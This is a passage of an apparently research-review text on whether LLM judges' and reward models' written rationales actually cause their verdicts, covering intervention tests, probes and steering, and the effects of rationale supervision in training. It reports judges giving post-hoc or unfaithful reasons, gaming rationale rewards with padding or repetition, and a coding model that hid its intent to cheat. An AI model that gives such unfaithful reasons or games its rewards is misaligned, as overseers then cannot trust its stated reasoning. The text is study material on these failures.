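A model may keep its answer when its reasoning is removed but change it when the reasoning is contradicted, even on the same task. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested both interventions on five small general-purpose models answering yes-or-no questions, using 50 correct answers for each combination of model and task. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. Replacing it with reasoning containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer changed more than half of the answers for every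 model on one task, spotting anachronisms in sentences about history.

The models could usually answer without their reasoning, but they often changed their answers to match reasoning that contradicted them. If a judge follows a pasted argument for B, the text can override the choice it would otherwise have made. But the judge's own text may have supported the response it was going to choose anyway, in which case the text made no difference to the verdict. Contradicting the text is therefore the better way to test whether the judge reads it, but if the question is whether the judge needed the text, it is better to remove it.

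*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) found a similar combination in LLaDA, a fact-checking diffusion model that fills in the words of its answer in any order instead of from left to right. The model settled on a verdict within the first few steps, before most of its justification existed. Yet when the researchers supplied a corrupted justification and let the model fill in only the verdict, the verdict depended strongly on the content of the justification. When they forced the wrong verdict and let the model write the justification, the justification contradicted that verdict and supported the correct one in 44% of cases.

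How much the text matters probably depends on how hard the case is. Li and colleagues inserted flawed steps halfway through Qwen3-4B's reasoning as it decided whether requests for music playlists were harmful or hateful, then tracked how far the model's internal state pointed in a direction associated with unsafe requests. The effect of a flawed step faded quickly in easy cases but lasted for many steps in hard ones. Some difference was to be expected, because they had defined hard cases as those where the errors damaged performance, but the internal measurements do agree with the behaviour. If judges are similar, a single dependence rate for a whole benchmark would hide a large difference between obvious pairs and close ones.

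### Causal Importance of Reasoning

Counting changed answers misses smaller effects, such as a cut that lowers the probability of a verdict from 97% to 60%. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, therefore measure probabilities. They cut the reasoning after each token in turn, make the model answer at once, and record the probability pₖ of the answer that it gave with the full text. If the text has T tokens,

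CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T.

CIR stands for Causal Importance of Reasoning, and p_T is the probability with the full text. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with those probabilities. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. A CIR of 0 means cutting the text anywhere leaves the probability of the answer unchanged.

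Here are two invented judges, with only four cuts to keep the sum short:

| Share of the text kept | Probability of the final verdict, judge 1 | Probability of the final verdict, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| CIR | below 0.001 | 0.11 |

Judge 1 had practically decided by the first cut, while judge 2 made up its mind in the last quarter of the text.

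The measure comes from a set of 40 puzzle tasks, and its scores there don't carry over to judges. After ordinary training on correct answers, a 3-billion-parameter model had a CIR below 0.1 on 18 of the tasks. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that on tasks where the score is close to zero, the model has in effect chosen its answer before it reasons. A puzzle can have thousands of possible answers, so the probability of the right one can rise from almost 0 to almost 1. A judge has only two options and may start by giving each a probability of 0.5. Even if it stays at 0.5 until the last word and then becomes certain, its CIR can't exceed about 0.22. Judge 2, which relies heavily on its text, would score only just above 0.1.

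CIR also depends on where in the text the decisive words are. Many rationales open with their conclusion, as in "A is better because it gives the right year." Cutting anything after the first few words would hardly change the verdict, so the CIR would be close to 0. But replacing the opening with "B is better" might reverse the verdict, which would mean that the verdict does depend on the text.

The same paper has a separate measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning, which comes closer to completeness. The researchers delete any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if that model reaches the same answer both times and 0 if it doesn't. This resembles hiding a judge's verdict and predicting it from the rationale. It tests whether the text contains enough for somebody else to reach an answer, but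 the original model may have used other information too. Reasoning can score high on one of the paper's two measures and low on the other, because a model's answer may not depend on a clear and thorough argument it has written, or may depend on notes too vague for anyone else to follow.

### Changing the order and keeping the content

In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that cutting text and inserting errors both change the information the model receives. An answer might change because the cut removed a surface clue, such as a mention of the answer, or because the inserted error added a new one. A high score could then reflect sensitivity to added or missing information rather than reliance on the reasoning. They also report that models trained with these scores as rewards learn to write less informative reasoning.

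The alternative in *CRoS* is to shuffle the steps. The researchers treat each line of the reasoning as a step, produce M reorderings that differ enough from the original, and compute

F = ℓ(original) − (1/M) Σ ℓ(reordered),

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer, given the question and that version of the text. A large F means that the answer becomes less likely when the steps are out of order, even though every step is still there.

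The objection is strong for small deletions but weaker for edits to the substance of an argument. If a verdict depends on the claim that B has the wrong date, changing that claim should change the verdict, and the test is meant to measure the effect of that change in information. Shuffling also suits some texts better than others. It makes a calculation incoherent, but a rationale that comments on accuracy, then tone, then length reads just as well in any order, so a judge could rely on all three comments and still get an F near 0.

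The score is also limited as evidence about a trained model because its probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model as it was before training. F measures how strongly that copy responds to the text, and the trained model may rely on the text more or less than the copy does.

For judges, a more useful control may be an edit of similar size that preserves the meaning. Suppose the verdict changes when "B has the wrong date" becomes "B has the right date", but not when it becomes "B's date is incorrect". Then the verdict probably didn't change merely because the text was edited.

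### Verdicts that copy the sentence before them

Some dependence on the text is trivial. Once a judge has written "So A is better", it will almost always give A as its verdict, whether or not the earlier reasons had any influence.

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studies judges that check claims against evidence. The judges could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting, or is insufficient. They often answered "supports" or "refutes" when the dataset's label was "conflicting". For example, the evidence on the claim "face masks cause hypoxia" refuted it for healthy people but raised a concern about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges answered "refutes", with an average stated confidence of 0.96.

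Xu checked whether "conflicting" had been a close second by looking at the probabilities that gpt-oss-120b assigned to the possible verdict words. Over 279 responses, the chosen word had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. In the 57 responses that took a side on conflicting evidence, "conflicting" was never among the twenty most likely tokens. The required format puts the reasoning before the verdict, so the verdict word only repeated a conclusion already in the reasoning.

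The probability of the final verdict word is therefore a poor measure of how close a decision was. For the same reason, tests that edit the text can mislead. If an experimenter edits a reason but leaves "So A is better" in place, the verdict will probably stay at A, and the reason will seem not to matter. If the experimenter cuts the text off just before that sentence, the probability may drop sharply, and the reasons will seem to matter more than they do. It is safer to edit the reason, delete everything after it, and let the judge write the rest again.

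A judge can also reach a verdict that its own notes count against. In another condition, Xu had judges list the evidence for and against a claim before deciding. When GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on a claim labelled "conflicting", its list included evidence for the other side in 18 of 27 cases, compared with 23 of 33 for Claude Sonnet 5. The judges had instructions not to collapse conflicting evidence into one direction, so these lists should have led to a different verdict. The judges may have considered the opposing evidence too minor to count, and nobody has independently rechecked the dataset's labels. Even so, a reader who saw only the lists would often have predicted a different verdict from the one the judge gave.

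### Answers that exist before the reasoning

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers examine and alter these in four main ways:

| Method | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a small classifier to predict something, such as the answer, from the activations |
| Steering | Adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs |
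| Patching | Copies activations from one run into another |
| Ablation | Removes a component or a direction |

Cox and colleagues used probes to test whether a model has an answer before it starts to reason. They recorded the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. The probe for each task was a direction, the average activations of examples that would end in "yes" minus the average of those that would end in "no". They tested how well this direction predicted the final answers to new questions. They measured this with AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, which is 0.5 for guessing.

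| Task | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Acceptable social behaviour | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Plausible sports statements | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 |

Prediction was worst on logical deduction, the task where reasoning helped most. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on that task from 65.4% to 89.6%. The models apparently worked out many of those answers while writing, and had reached most of their other answers before they started.

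Steering along the same direction often reversed the answer, usually far more often than equally strong steering in an unrelated direction. The written reasoning then changed to fit the new answer in one of two ways. Sometimes the model invented a premise, as when a steered model claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and judged a sentence about him accordingly. Other times it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Both would look like ordinary mistakes to a reader who didn't know about the steering.

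The steering result is weaker evidence of an early decision than the probe result is. Cox and colleagues applied the steering to every token the model generated, so it could have changed the reasoning, which could then have changed the answer. Steering only the activations before the reasoning would better distinguish this effect from an early decision. In a reasoning model they also tested, steering rarely reversed the answer in either direction.

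An answer that a probe can read early may still change. Probes were almost perfect on the anachronism task, the same task where misleading reasoning overturned more than half of the answers. If a probe could read a judge's preference early, that would show that the judge didn't need the written reasoning to form it, but the reasoning might still have reversed it.

These experiments tested question answering in models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Judging has a similar form, with two options and many pairs that are easy to decide, so it would be unsurprising if judges also formed preferences early, but the rates could be quite different.

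### Inside the judges

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) is the largest study of judges' activations. It covers 64 open-weight models (55 generative judges and 9 scalar reward models) and examines whether a judge that gives the wrong verdict lacks the information needed to give the right one.

Mukherjee and Sitaram's main test used the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the response that looks better is actually worse. The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with the human labels on 45.6% of pairs, worse than guessing. Probes trained on the same judges' activations agreed on 84.6%. But always picking the shorter response scores 79.9% on this set, so a probe could do well just by detecting length. With the influence of length and eight other surface features removed, the probes scored 68.6%, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored 50.7%. The judges' activations therefore contained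 some information about quality that their verdicts didn't reflect.

The advantage was smaller elsewhere. Across eight benchmarks the probes beat the raw verdicts by an average of 12 percentage points, and they did best where length was a strong clue to the label. On JudgeBench, where length carries almost no information, they did no better than averaging the verdicts from both response orders. They also gave no advantage on two tasks where the judge scored one response at a time.

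Mukherjee and Sitaram then intervened on 41 of the judges. For each pair, they ran the judge again with the two responses swapped, copied the activations from that run into the original run at one layer, and checked whether the verdict changed. In the typical judge, copying the activations first changed the verdict at 58% of the way through the layers. The verdict wasn't directly readable from the activations until 91% of the way through. These depths are approximate, since they tried ten layers per judge on only 8 to 12 pairs.

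They also found parts of the models that carry particular biases. Ablating a few components reduced the bias based on a response's position by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random components. Removing a direction associated with length eliminated the bias towards longer responses, and even slightly reversed it, but didn't improve agreement with human labels.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for seven judges and seven types of bias. When an input triggers a bias, the judge's activations shift away from where they normally lie, along a small number of directions. Steering along such directions both raised and lowered scores, while steering along random directions had much less effect.

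It is tempting to say that such a judge "knew" the right answer and ignored it. Mukherjee and Sitaram avoid this by separating three claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Status in their study |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A probe can predict the human preference from the activations | Shown |
| The activations influence the verdict | Changing them changes the verdict | Shown |
| The judge used that information to decide | Evidence that this information drove this verdict | Open |

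A judge's activations might represent both that response A is longer and that response B has the right date, even if the judge chooses A only for its length. A probe trained on human labels would still pick up the date, and patching in activations from the swapped run would still reverse the verdict, because they carry the lengths along with everything else. Both experiments would succeed even though the date had no effect on the verdict. Consistent with this, the layer at which patching first worked in a judge had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much its probe improved on its verdicts.

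The study provides less evidence about written reasoning. Each raw verdict took a single pass through the model, so the judges seem to have chosen without writing reasons first. The results therefore describe a judge's state when it has to answer immediately. One appendix table lists a value of about 0.80 for "CoT pre-commit", which might be the share of verdicts settled before the reasoning, but the paper doesn't explain how it was measured.

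### Replaying a reward model's reasoning

*Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a replacement test on LatentGRM, a trained generative reward model that, unusually, reasons in a series of vectors instead of words. Each vector is a weighted mixture of the representations of several tokens. LatentGRM uses about 75 vectors where a matching judge that writes text uses 600 to 700 tokens. The prompt contains a rubric, a list of criteria for the comparison.

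The researchers changed one rubric criterion at a time for 398 pairs of responses. In one pair, a user asks who created Superman. One response names the two creators and the year, and the other adds the first comic and its publisher. The criterion was a concise answer in the original rubric, a brief answer in the control version, and thorough and enriching detail in the altered version, which favours the more detailed response.

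Next they separated the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reasoning. They restored the original rubric, but made the judge continue from vectors that it had generated under the altered one. They measured the shift in the log-odds of the response that the altered criterion favours:

| Rubric in the prompt | Reasoning generated under | Average shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original rubric | 0 (baseline) |
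| Original | Altered rubric | 2.75 |
| Altered | Altered rubric | 4.58 |

The judge's preference depends on what its reasoning contains. Replacing the reasoning while holding the prompt fixed shifted the log-odds by 2.75, or a factor of about 16 in the odds. Reasoning generated under the reworded control had a much smaller effect.

The last two rows also test completeness, although Yuan and colleagues don't present them that way. The reasoning is the same in both rows, and only the rubric in the prompt differs. The difference of 1.83 means that changing the rubric still multiplies the odds by about 6, so the reasoning isn't complete, even though the preference depends on it.

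In this case the extra influence is harmless, because a judge ought to follow its rubric. Experimenters could use the same design to find influences that a developer wouldn't want. For example, they could generate a judge's reasoning for one pair of responses, pad the losing response, and replay the original reasoning with the padded version. If the preference moved, length would be affecting it by a route other than the reasoning. The results are averages of log-odds, so they don't show how often the final verdict would change.

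A second model can translate LatentGRM's vectors into text. It recovered which criteria each response met with an F1 score of 98.9%, compared with 40.2% for a version that saw only the prompt. But that test used vectors compressed from evaluations a teacher model had already written. It shows that the vectors can hold such an evaluation, not that translating the judge's own vectors would explain its verdicts.

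Yuan and colleagues also trained a judge on the same data to give only the verdict. These are its accuracies beside those of the matching judge that writes text:

| Benchmark | Verdict only, one run | With text, one run | Verdict only, five votes | With text, five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench Chat | 90.9% | 89.8% | 91.6% | 91.8% |
| RewardBench Chat Hard | 67.2% | 69.8% | 67.4% | 70.5% |
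| RewardBench 2 Precise IF | 35.9% | 31.9% | 41.6% | 45.0% |
| RewardBench 2 Focus | 85.2% | 77.9% | 86.6% | 81.1% |

On a single run, the judge without reasoning did better on three of the four. An 8-billion-parameter model can evidently pick the winner of many of these pairs without writing anything, so a judge of that size could often have a verdict before it writes its rationale. But the two judges were trained separately and may reach the same verdicts in different ways, so this result doesn't show that the judge that writes text makes no use of it.

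### Which tests have used reward models

Most of the methods come from work on other tasks, and the studies discussed here applied few of them to trained generative reward models:

| Test | Systems tested | Any trained generative reward models? |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting or removing the text | Small general models on puzzles and question answering | No |
| Inserting errors or opposing reasons | Small general models on question answering and safety; a diffusion model on fact-checking | No |
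| Reordering the steps | Gemma 3 4B on puzzles | No |
| Decoding and steering answers | Small general models on question answering | No |
| Probabilities of the verdict word | gpt-oss-120b as a fact-checker | No |
| Probes on judges | 50 generative judges | Six purpose-built judges, apparently without written reasoning |
| Patching and steering judges | 41 of those 50 | No separate results for purpose-built judges |
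| Replacing the reasoning | LatentGRM | Yes, with vectors instead of words |

The replay experiment would be simple to repeat with ordinary text on an open-weight judge, since the experimenter can paste in any rationale or thinking trace. It is much harder with a hosted reasoning model, because an outsider can't replace the hidden trace.

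## What does training do to the reasons a judge gives?

Most preference datasets record which response won but not why, so a developer who wants a judge that writes reasons needs another source for them. A cheap way to get them is to tell a language model which response won and ask it for a justification. A judge trained on these justifications learns to imitate text that was written with the winner already known.

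### Reasons written to fit a known winner

Mahan and colleagues tried this in 2024 alongside other training methods. Their prompt showed a model both responses and ended by asking why A is better than B, or why B is better than A, depending on the label. They then trained a judge on the resulting rationales. The judge saw the request and the responses but not the label, and training minimised

loss = −log π(r | x) − log π(v | x, r),

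where x is the request and responses, r the rationale and v the labelled winner. The first term teaches the judge to write the rationale, and the second teaches it to give the right verdict afterwards.

The winner shaped the rationale when the data was made, but the trained judge writes the rationale first. If it imitated its training data perfectly, the probability of a given rationale would be

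P(r | x) = Σ P(v | x) × q(r | x, v), summed over the two possible winners,

where q is the model that wrote the justifications. Picking a winner and then arguing for it would produce exactly the same mix of texts. The formula doesn't show what happens inside the judge, since different computations can produce the same texts. But a reader shouldn't assume that the judge weighed the responses and arrived at a conclusion just because its rationale is laid out that way.

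The judge trained on rationales it had not written did as well as the best reasoning judges in the study on pairs like those in its training data, but worse than the untrained model on RewardBench, which contains other material. Mahan and colleagues suspect that these rationales were too unlike what the judge would have written itself. Their most successful judge learned by comparing its own rationales that led to right verdicts with those that led to wrong ones.

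Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, applied the idea on a much larger scale. They first trained a "preference-proving model" on about 40,500 HelpSteer3 pairs with human feedback. It takes a pair and a label and writes a "proof" that the label is right. They used it to produce rationales for a million labelled pairs, sampling four proofs per pair and keeping the one with the highest

score = −log π(z | x, v) / log π(z),

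where z is the proof. Both logarithms are negative, so the score is too, and a score closer to zero is better. A proof with a log-probability of −100 by itself and −50 given the pair and label scores −0.5. A stock proof that goes from −60 to −50 scores −0.83. The score therefore favours proofs that are specific to the pair, but it doesn't check whether they are true.

The next stage used pairs without labels. In each of three rounds, the judge predicted the winners, the researchers kept the 500,000 most confident predictions, and the preference-proving model wrote a rationale for each. The judge then trained on those rationales instead of its own, because the researchers expected a specialised model to write better ones. The preference-proving model had no information about how the judge made its predictions. If the judge had picked a response for its length, the rationale would probably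 have discussed accuracy or clarity, and the judge would have learned to give that explanation for the same kind of choice.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter judge scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can detect subtle errors despite differences in style. A judge trained on the same labelled pairs without rationales scored 79.2%, though it was also trained without the unlabelled data and the final round on human rationales. A method like this can improve verdicts. Readers can still check whether the reasons are true, but the reasons are poor evidence of how the judge decided, because it learned them from a model that was only asked to defend a given result.

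### Why right verdicts don't require good reasons

Many recent judges learn by reinforcement learning instead. In outcome-only training, a judgment earns 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Sun and colleagues point out that the average reward is then

average reward = E[ π(v* | x) ],

where v* is the labelled winner and π(v* | x) is the total probability that the judge ends up choosing it, whatever it writes on the way. Suppose two judges each choose correctly 80% of the time. One finds the miscalculation in the losing response, and the other compliments the winner's layout. Both earn 0.8.

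The reward ignores the reasons, but training still changes them. GRPO, the algorithm used in two of the main studies of rationale supervision, samples several judgments of the same pair and gives each one

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training applies a judgment's advantage to every token in it. If six out of eight judgments are right, each of the six gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each of the other two gets −1.73. If two of the six rest on a false claim, training makes that claim more likely too.

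Training over many pairs should make false claims rarer if they tend to produce wrong verdicts. This works only to the extent that the verdict depends on the written reasons. When a judge can pick the winner without them, as the small models in several experiments often could, the reward does not prevent the reasons from getting worse.

### How much do the reasons decline?

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained judges in two ways from the same starting point, once for correct verdicts only and once for correct verdicts and good reasons. Under outcome-only training, Rationale Consistency, the share of human reasons that the judge recovers, fell 16% on HelpSteer3, from 0.2505 to 0.2108. On creative writing, with different annotators, it fell 30%, from 0.2385 to 0.1677. Rewards for correct verdicts rose almost identically under both kinds of training, so a developer watching only accuracy wouldn't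 have noticed the decline.

The kinds of reasons changed more. One-sided praise, which commends one response without comparing it with the other, rose from 17.76% to 61.97% of reasons. Uncheckable claims and remarks about style also became more common, while reasons that cited something concrete became rarer.

Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge abandons laborious checking for easier cues, and that it often picks the winner first and then praises it. Both conclusions are plausible, but the study measured only the judge's written text. A judge could check a calculation as carefully as before and stop writing about it, because training doesn't reward writing about it. Part of the shift may also be in phrasing. "B names the product" is one-sided praise and "B names the product and A doesn't" is a comparison, but both could come from the same observation. That might help explain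 why one-sided praise more than tripled while the judge recovered only 16% fewer of the human reasons.

Lai and colleagues found a less uniform pattern. They trained two Qwen3 models for correct verdicts and measured spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts with a rationale that misses the decisive factor:

| Judge | Benchmark | Before training | After outcome-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
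| 14B | HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 46.9% |
| 14B | RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 29.0% |
| 14B | PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 45.7% |
| 8B | HelpSteer3 | 45.8% | 44.6% |
| 8B | RewardBench 2 | 24.6% | 25.9% |
| 8B | PPE-Preference | 45.2% | 47.4% |

The 14B judge got clearly worse on all three benchmarks. The 8B judge hardly changed, and on HelpSteer3 it improved slightly. On RewardBench 2, the 8B judge's accuracy rose from 82.7% to 89.2%, which raised the share of pairs it judged correctly with an acceptable explanation from 62.4% to 66.1%. Lai and colleagues say that outcome-only training encourages superficial heuristics, but their results support this much better for the 14B judge than for the 8B judge. They report only one training run for each, so it is hard to tell whether size caused the difference.

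In a third comparison, Wang, Wang and colleagues counted the distinct adjectives and verbs in critiques from two judges whose training differed only in the reward. The judge rewarded only for outcomes used 1,633, while the one also rewarded for its critiques used 4,436. The first judge relied more on words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful", and the second on words such as "incorrect", "unusable" and "unrelated". The comparison doesn't include the model before training, so we can't tell how much of the gap is a decline under the first reward and how much is an improvement under the second.

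The evidence justifies treating a decline in rationale quality as a real risk of outcome-only training, and re-reading a sample of rationales after each training round. It doesn't establish a typical rate of decline.

### Four ways to reward reasons

The simplest remedy is to make part of the reward depend on the text. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply two scores:

reward = rationale score × outcome,

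where the outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The rationale score is average precision, which compares the judge's ordered list with the human reasons and gives more credit for matches near the top. If there are H human reasons,

rationale score = (1/H) Σ P(k), summed over each position k that holds a match,

where P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that match. Suppose annotators gave three reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The score is (1 + 2/3) / 3, or 0.56. If the matches are in second and third place, it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 3, or 0.39.

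Under this formula, reasons listed after the last match don't affect the score, so a judge can add any number of bad ones without lowering its score, and one of them might match by luck. Wang, Liu and colleagues limit the length of the list when they test judges but not when they train them. Padding therefore can't explain the gains they measured, but it could still clutter the rationales that users see.

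Lai and colleagues use a stricter rule. A judgment earns 1 if the verdict is correct and a grader model finds that the rationale names the decisive factors in the reference, and 0 otherwise. As in their benchmarks, Gemini-3-Pro supplied the references, in most cases after being given the winner. The judge therefore still learns from justifications of a known result, but it has to match their substance rather than their wording.

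Wang, Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the ordinary reward:

reward = 1 + λ × critique score for a correct verdict, and 0 for a wrong one,

with λ between 0 and 1. The critique score is 1 if the main points of the judge's critique overlap sufficiently with those of a human critique, and 0 otherwise. An output in the wrong format earns −1. These are the rewards under the three schemes:

| Judgment | Product | Joint condition | Added bonus |
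|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict, reasons match | Up to 1 | 1 | 1 + λ |
| Correct verdict, no reasons match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Human critiques are scarce, so Wang, Wang and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the reward. It learns from pairs that have human critiques by minimising the squared error between its prediction and the reward from the formula. On pairs that have only a label, its prediction R̂ replaces the bonus:

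reward = 1 + max(0, R̂ − 1) for a correct verdict.

The predictor has to keep learning while the judge trains. A frozen predictor became less accurate as the judge's critiques drifted away from the ones it had learned on. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed, with plain outcome rewards elsewhere, worked worse than using no bonus.

Sun and colleagues avoid reference reasons and use preference pairs of judgments instead of a reward. For each training example, they sample eight judgments, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B, and score each one as

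total = (O + 0.5 × Q) / 1.5,

where O is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and Q is their overall score for the rationale, from 0 to 1. A correct verdict with the worst possible rationale gets 0.67, and a wrong verdict with the best possible one gets 0.33, so a good argument can't rescue a wrong answer. The judge learns to make the highest-scoring judgment more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one.

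A judge trained only on outcomes learns nothing from examples where all eight verdicts are correct. Sun and colleagues still pair the best rationale with the worst in these examples if their scores differ by more than 0.25. The two judgments about the travel time of light, with scores of 0.981 and 0.488, form such a pair. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs are of this kind.

### Better reasons, and somewhat better verdicts

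Each of the four methods improves the text by its own measure. With the product reward, Rationale Consistency on HelpSteer3 rose from 0.2505 before training to 0.3718, and one-sided praise fell to 0.05% of reasons. With the joint condition, spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 fell to 29.2% for the 14B judge and 34.6% for the 8B judge, and both judges also improved on the other two benchmarks.

Some of this improvement is narrow. The product reward trained the judge on HelpSteer3 reasons, and its consistency on creative writing rose from 0.2385 to 0.2526, a small change for 207 pairs. The judge still did much better on creative writing than the outcome-only version, so the reward seems to have prevented a decline more than it taught a general skill. Lai and colleagues used different graders for training and testing, but Gemini-3-Pro wrote or compiled the reference reasons for both, so their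 judges may partly have learned which reasons Gemini-3-Pro tends to give.

The results from Sun and colleagues are harder to explain that way. Their training used no human reasons, yet average precision against human reasons rose from 0.2059 to 0.2624. When training left out the pairs in which every verdict was correct, it reached only 0.2212. Conclusions that don't follow from their premises fell from 21.5% of reasons to 3.3%. Vague claims of correctness fell less, from 35.0% to 25.1%.

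Accuracy usually improves as well, by amounts that vary a lot:

| Method and judge | Benchmark | Outcome only | Reasons supervised too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Product, Qwen3-14B | JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Product, Qwen3-30B-A3B | RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Product, Qwen3-30B-A3B | JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Joint condition, Qwen3-14B | HelpSteer3 | 75.5% | 76.3% |
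| Joint condition, Qwen3-14B | RewardBench 2 | 88.1% | 92.0% |
| Joint condition, Qwen3-8B | HelpSteer3 | 72.9% | 73.1% |
| Joint condition, Qwen3-8B | RewardBench 2 | 89.2% | 89.8% |
| Added bonus, 7B | Average of seven | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| Preference pairs, Qwen3-8B | RM-Bench | 73.5% | 76.2% |
| Preference pairs, Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench, both orders | 48.3% | 52.0% |

The paper reports an average of 64.8% for the bonus, but the bonus's seven scores average 63.4%. Only comparisons within a row are safe. GRAM-R², for example, scores 85.7% on RM-Bench in its own paper but 69.8% in the tests by Sun and colleagues.

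Under the joint condition, the 8B judge's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was ten points lower than under outcome-only training, but its accuracy was only 0.2 points higher. The improved rationales could mean that the judge had better grounds for its correct verdicts or that it described its grounds better. Neither measure distinguishes between these explanations.

### Text that chases the score

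Training also raised judges' critique scores without improving their critiques. When Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded recall, the share of points raised by humans that a critique covers, the judge made too many criticisms, and its benchmark results fell as its reward rose. They switched to F1, which also penalises unmatched points, but after long training the judge began repeating the same criticism and its verdicts got worse. They then instructed the grader to check for repetition.

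A rationale that reads well but has nothing to do with the verdict would be more worrying than a critique that repeats itself, which a reader would easily spot. Something close to this happened when Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the rationale. The judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. They mention the result in a short note and don't say how often it happened, but it means a judge can learn to write reasons that match human ones without learning to follow them.

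Restoring the outcome reward removes the incentive for contradictions, because only a correct verdict now earns anything. But it doesn't require the reasons to produce the verdict. Suppose that, for a given pair, one process in the judge writes the rationale and a separate one picks the winner. The product reward would then average

E[rationale score] × P(correct verdict).

If a judge produces its reasons and its verdicts by separate processes, and both closely match the annotators', it receives nearly the maximum reward. Its reasons and verdicts will also agree with each other, because both agree with the annotators'. A judge that actually decides by its stated reasons receives no more reward than this one.

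In the Berlin Wall example, the reward favours the unfaithful explanation. The rationale about the correct year receives the full reward, whereas the faithful one about length receives nothing under the product reward or the joint condition and loses the bonus under the third scheme. Training therefore teaches the judge to stop giving the one explanation that would have revealed its preference for length. It discourages the preference itself only on pairs where the longer response is worse.

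### How much a good rationale still tells the reader

The loss can be put in numbers. Suppose 70% of a judge's correct verdicts rest on good grounds and 30% on a shortcut. Before rationale supervision, the judge writes a convincing, accurate rationale for 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. A reader who sees such a rationale can put the chance of good grounds at

(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 87.5%.

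Suppose training raises the rate of good rationales to 95% when the judge has good grounds and 85% when it uses a shortcut. The same calculation then gives a 72% chance that a good rationale reflects good grounds, barely above the 70% the reader could have assumed without reading anything. All these figures are invented, but the principle holds for any text rewarded in this way. A good rationale is informative only to the extent that good grounds produce one more often than a shortcut does, and a reward for good rationales applies in both cases.

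Training may also increase the share of verdicts with good grounds. If that share rose to 80% in the example, a good rationale would raise the reader's confidence that the verdict has good grounds to about 82%. The reader would be right to trust this judge's verdicts more than before, but almost none of that trust would come from the rationale. None of this affects what the reader can learn from the text about soundness, because a true statement about a response is still true if the judge was rewarded for making it.

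Research on other reasoning models suggests that the concern is realistic. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that a model penalised for writing about its intention to cheat on coding tasks learned to hide the intention and often kept cheating. *CRoS* also found less informative reasoning in models rewarded for relying on it. Neither study involved preference judges, and rewarding a judge for finding a real error is different from penalising a model for admitting that it intends to cheat. But both give the model an incentive to write something other than its true reason when that reason would score badly.

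Training a judge to look for the decisive error could also bring that error into its decision, because a judge usually writes its reasons before its verdict. Sun and colleagues have some indirect evidence of this. They edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the assessment of that issue in the rationale changed too. For the judge based on Llama 3.1 8B, training raised the share of rationales in which it did from 64.5% to 88.9%. The share that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1%. These results suggest that training ties the rationale more closely to the content of the responses, but the test didn't measure whether the verdict depends on the rationale.

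Sun and colleagues' judges also became less sensitive to the order of the responses. The share of verdicts that stayed the same after a swap rose from 61.2% to 74.2% for the Llama judge and from 67.9% to 81.4% for the Qwen judge. Order is an irrelevant feature that affects verdicts, so this is half of a before-and-after cue test. The other half would be to check whether the rationales mention order when a swap still reverses the verdict, but they don't report that.

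The main experiments behind the other three methods also lack a cue test before and after training. One would be fairly easy to run, since Lai et al. and Sun et al. have released their models. A researcher could attach date or author labels to the same pairs and test three versions of a judge: untrained, trained on outcomes, and trained on outcomes and reasons. If rationale supervision makes judges decide on better grounds, the labels should reverse fewer verdicts. If it mainly improves the writing, the labels should reverse about as many verdicts as they do without it, but the rationales for those verdicts should mention the labels less often.

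## Do better reasons predict a better preference model in use?

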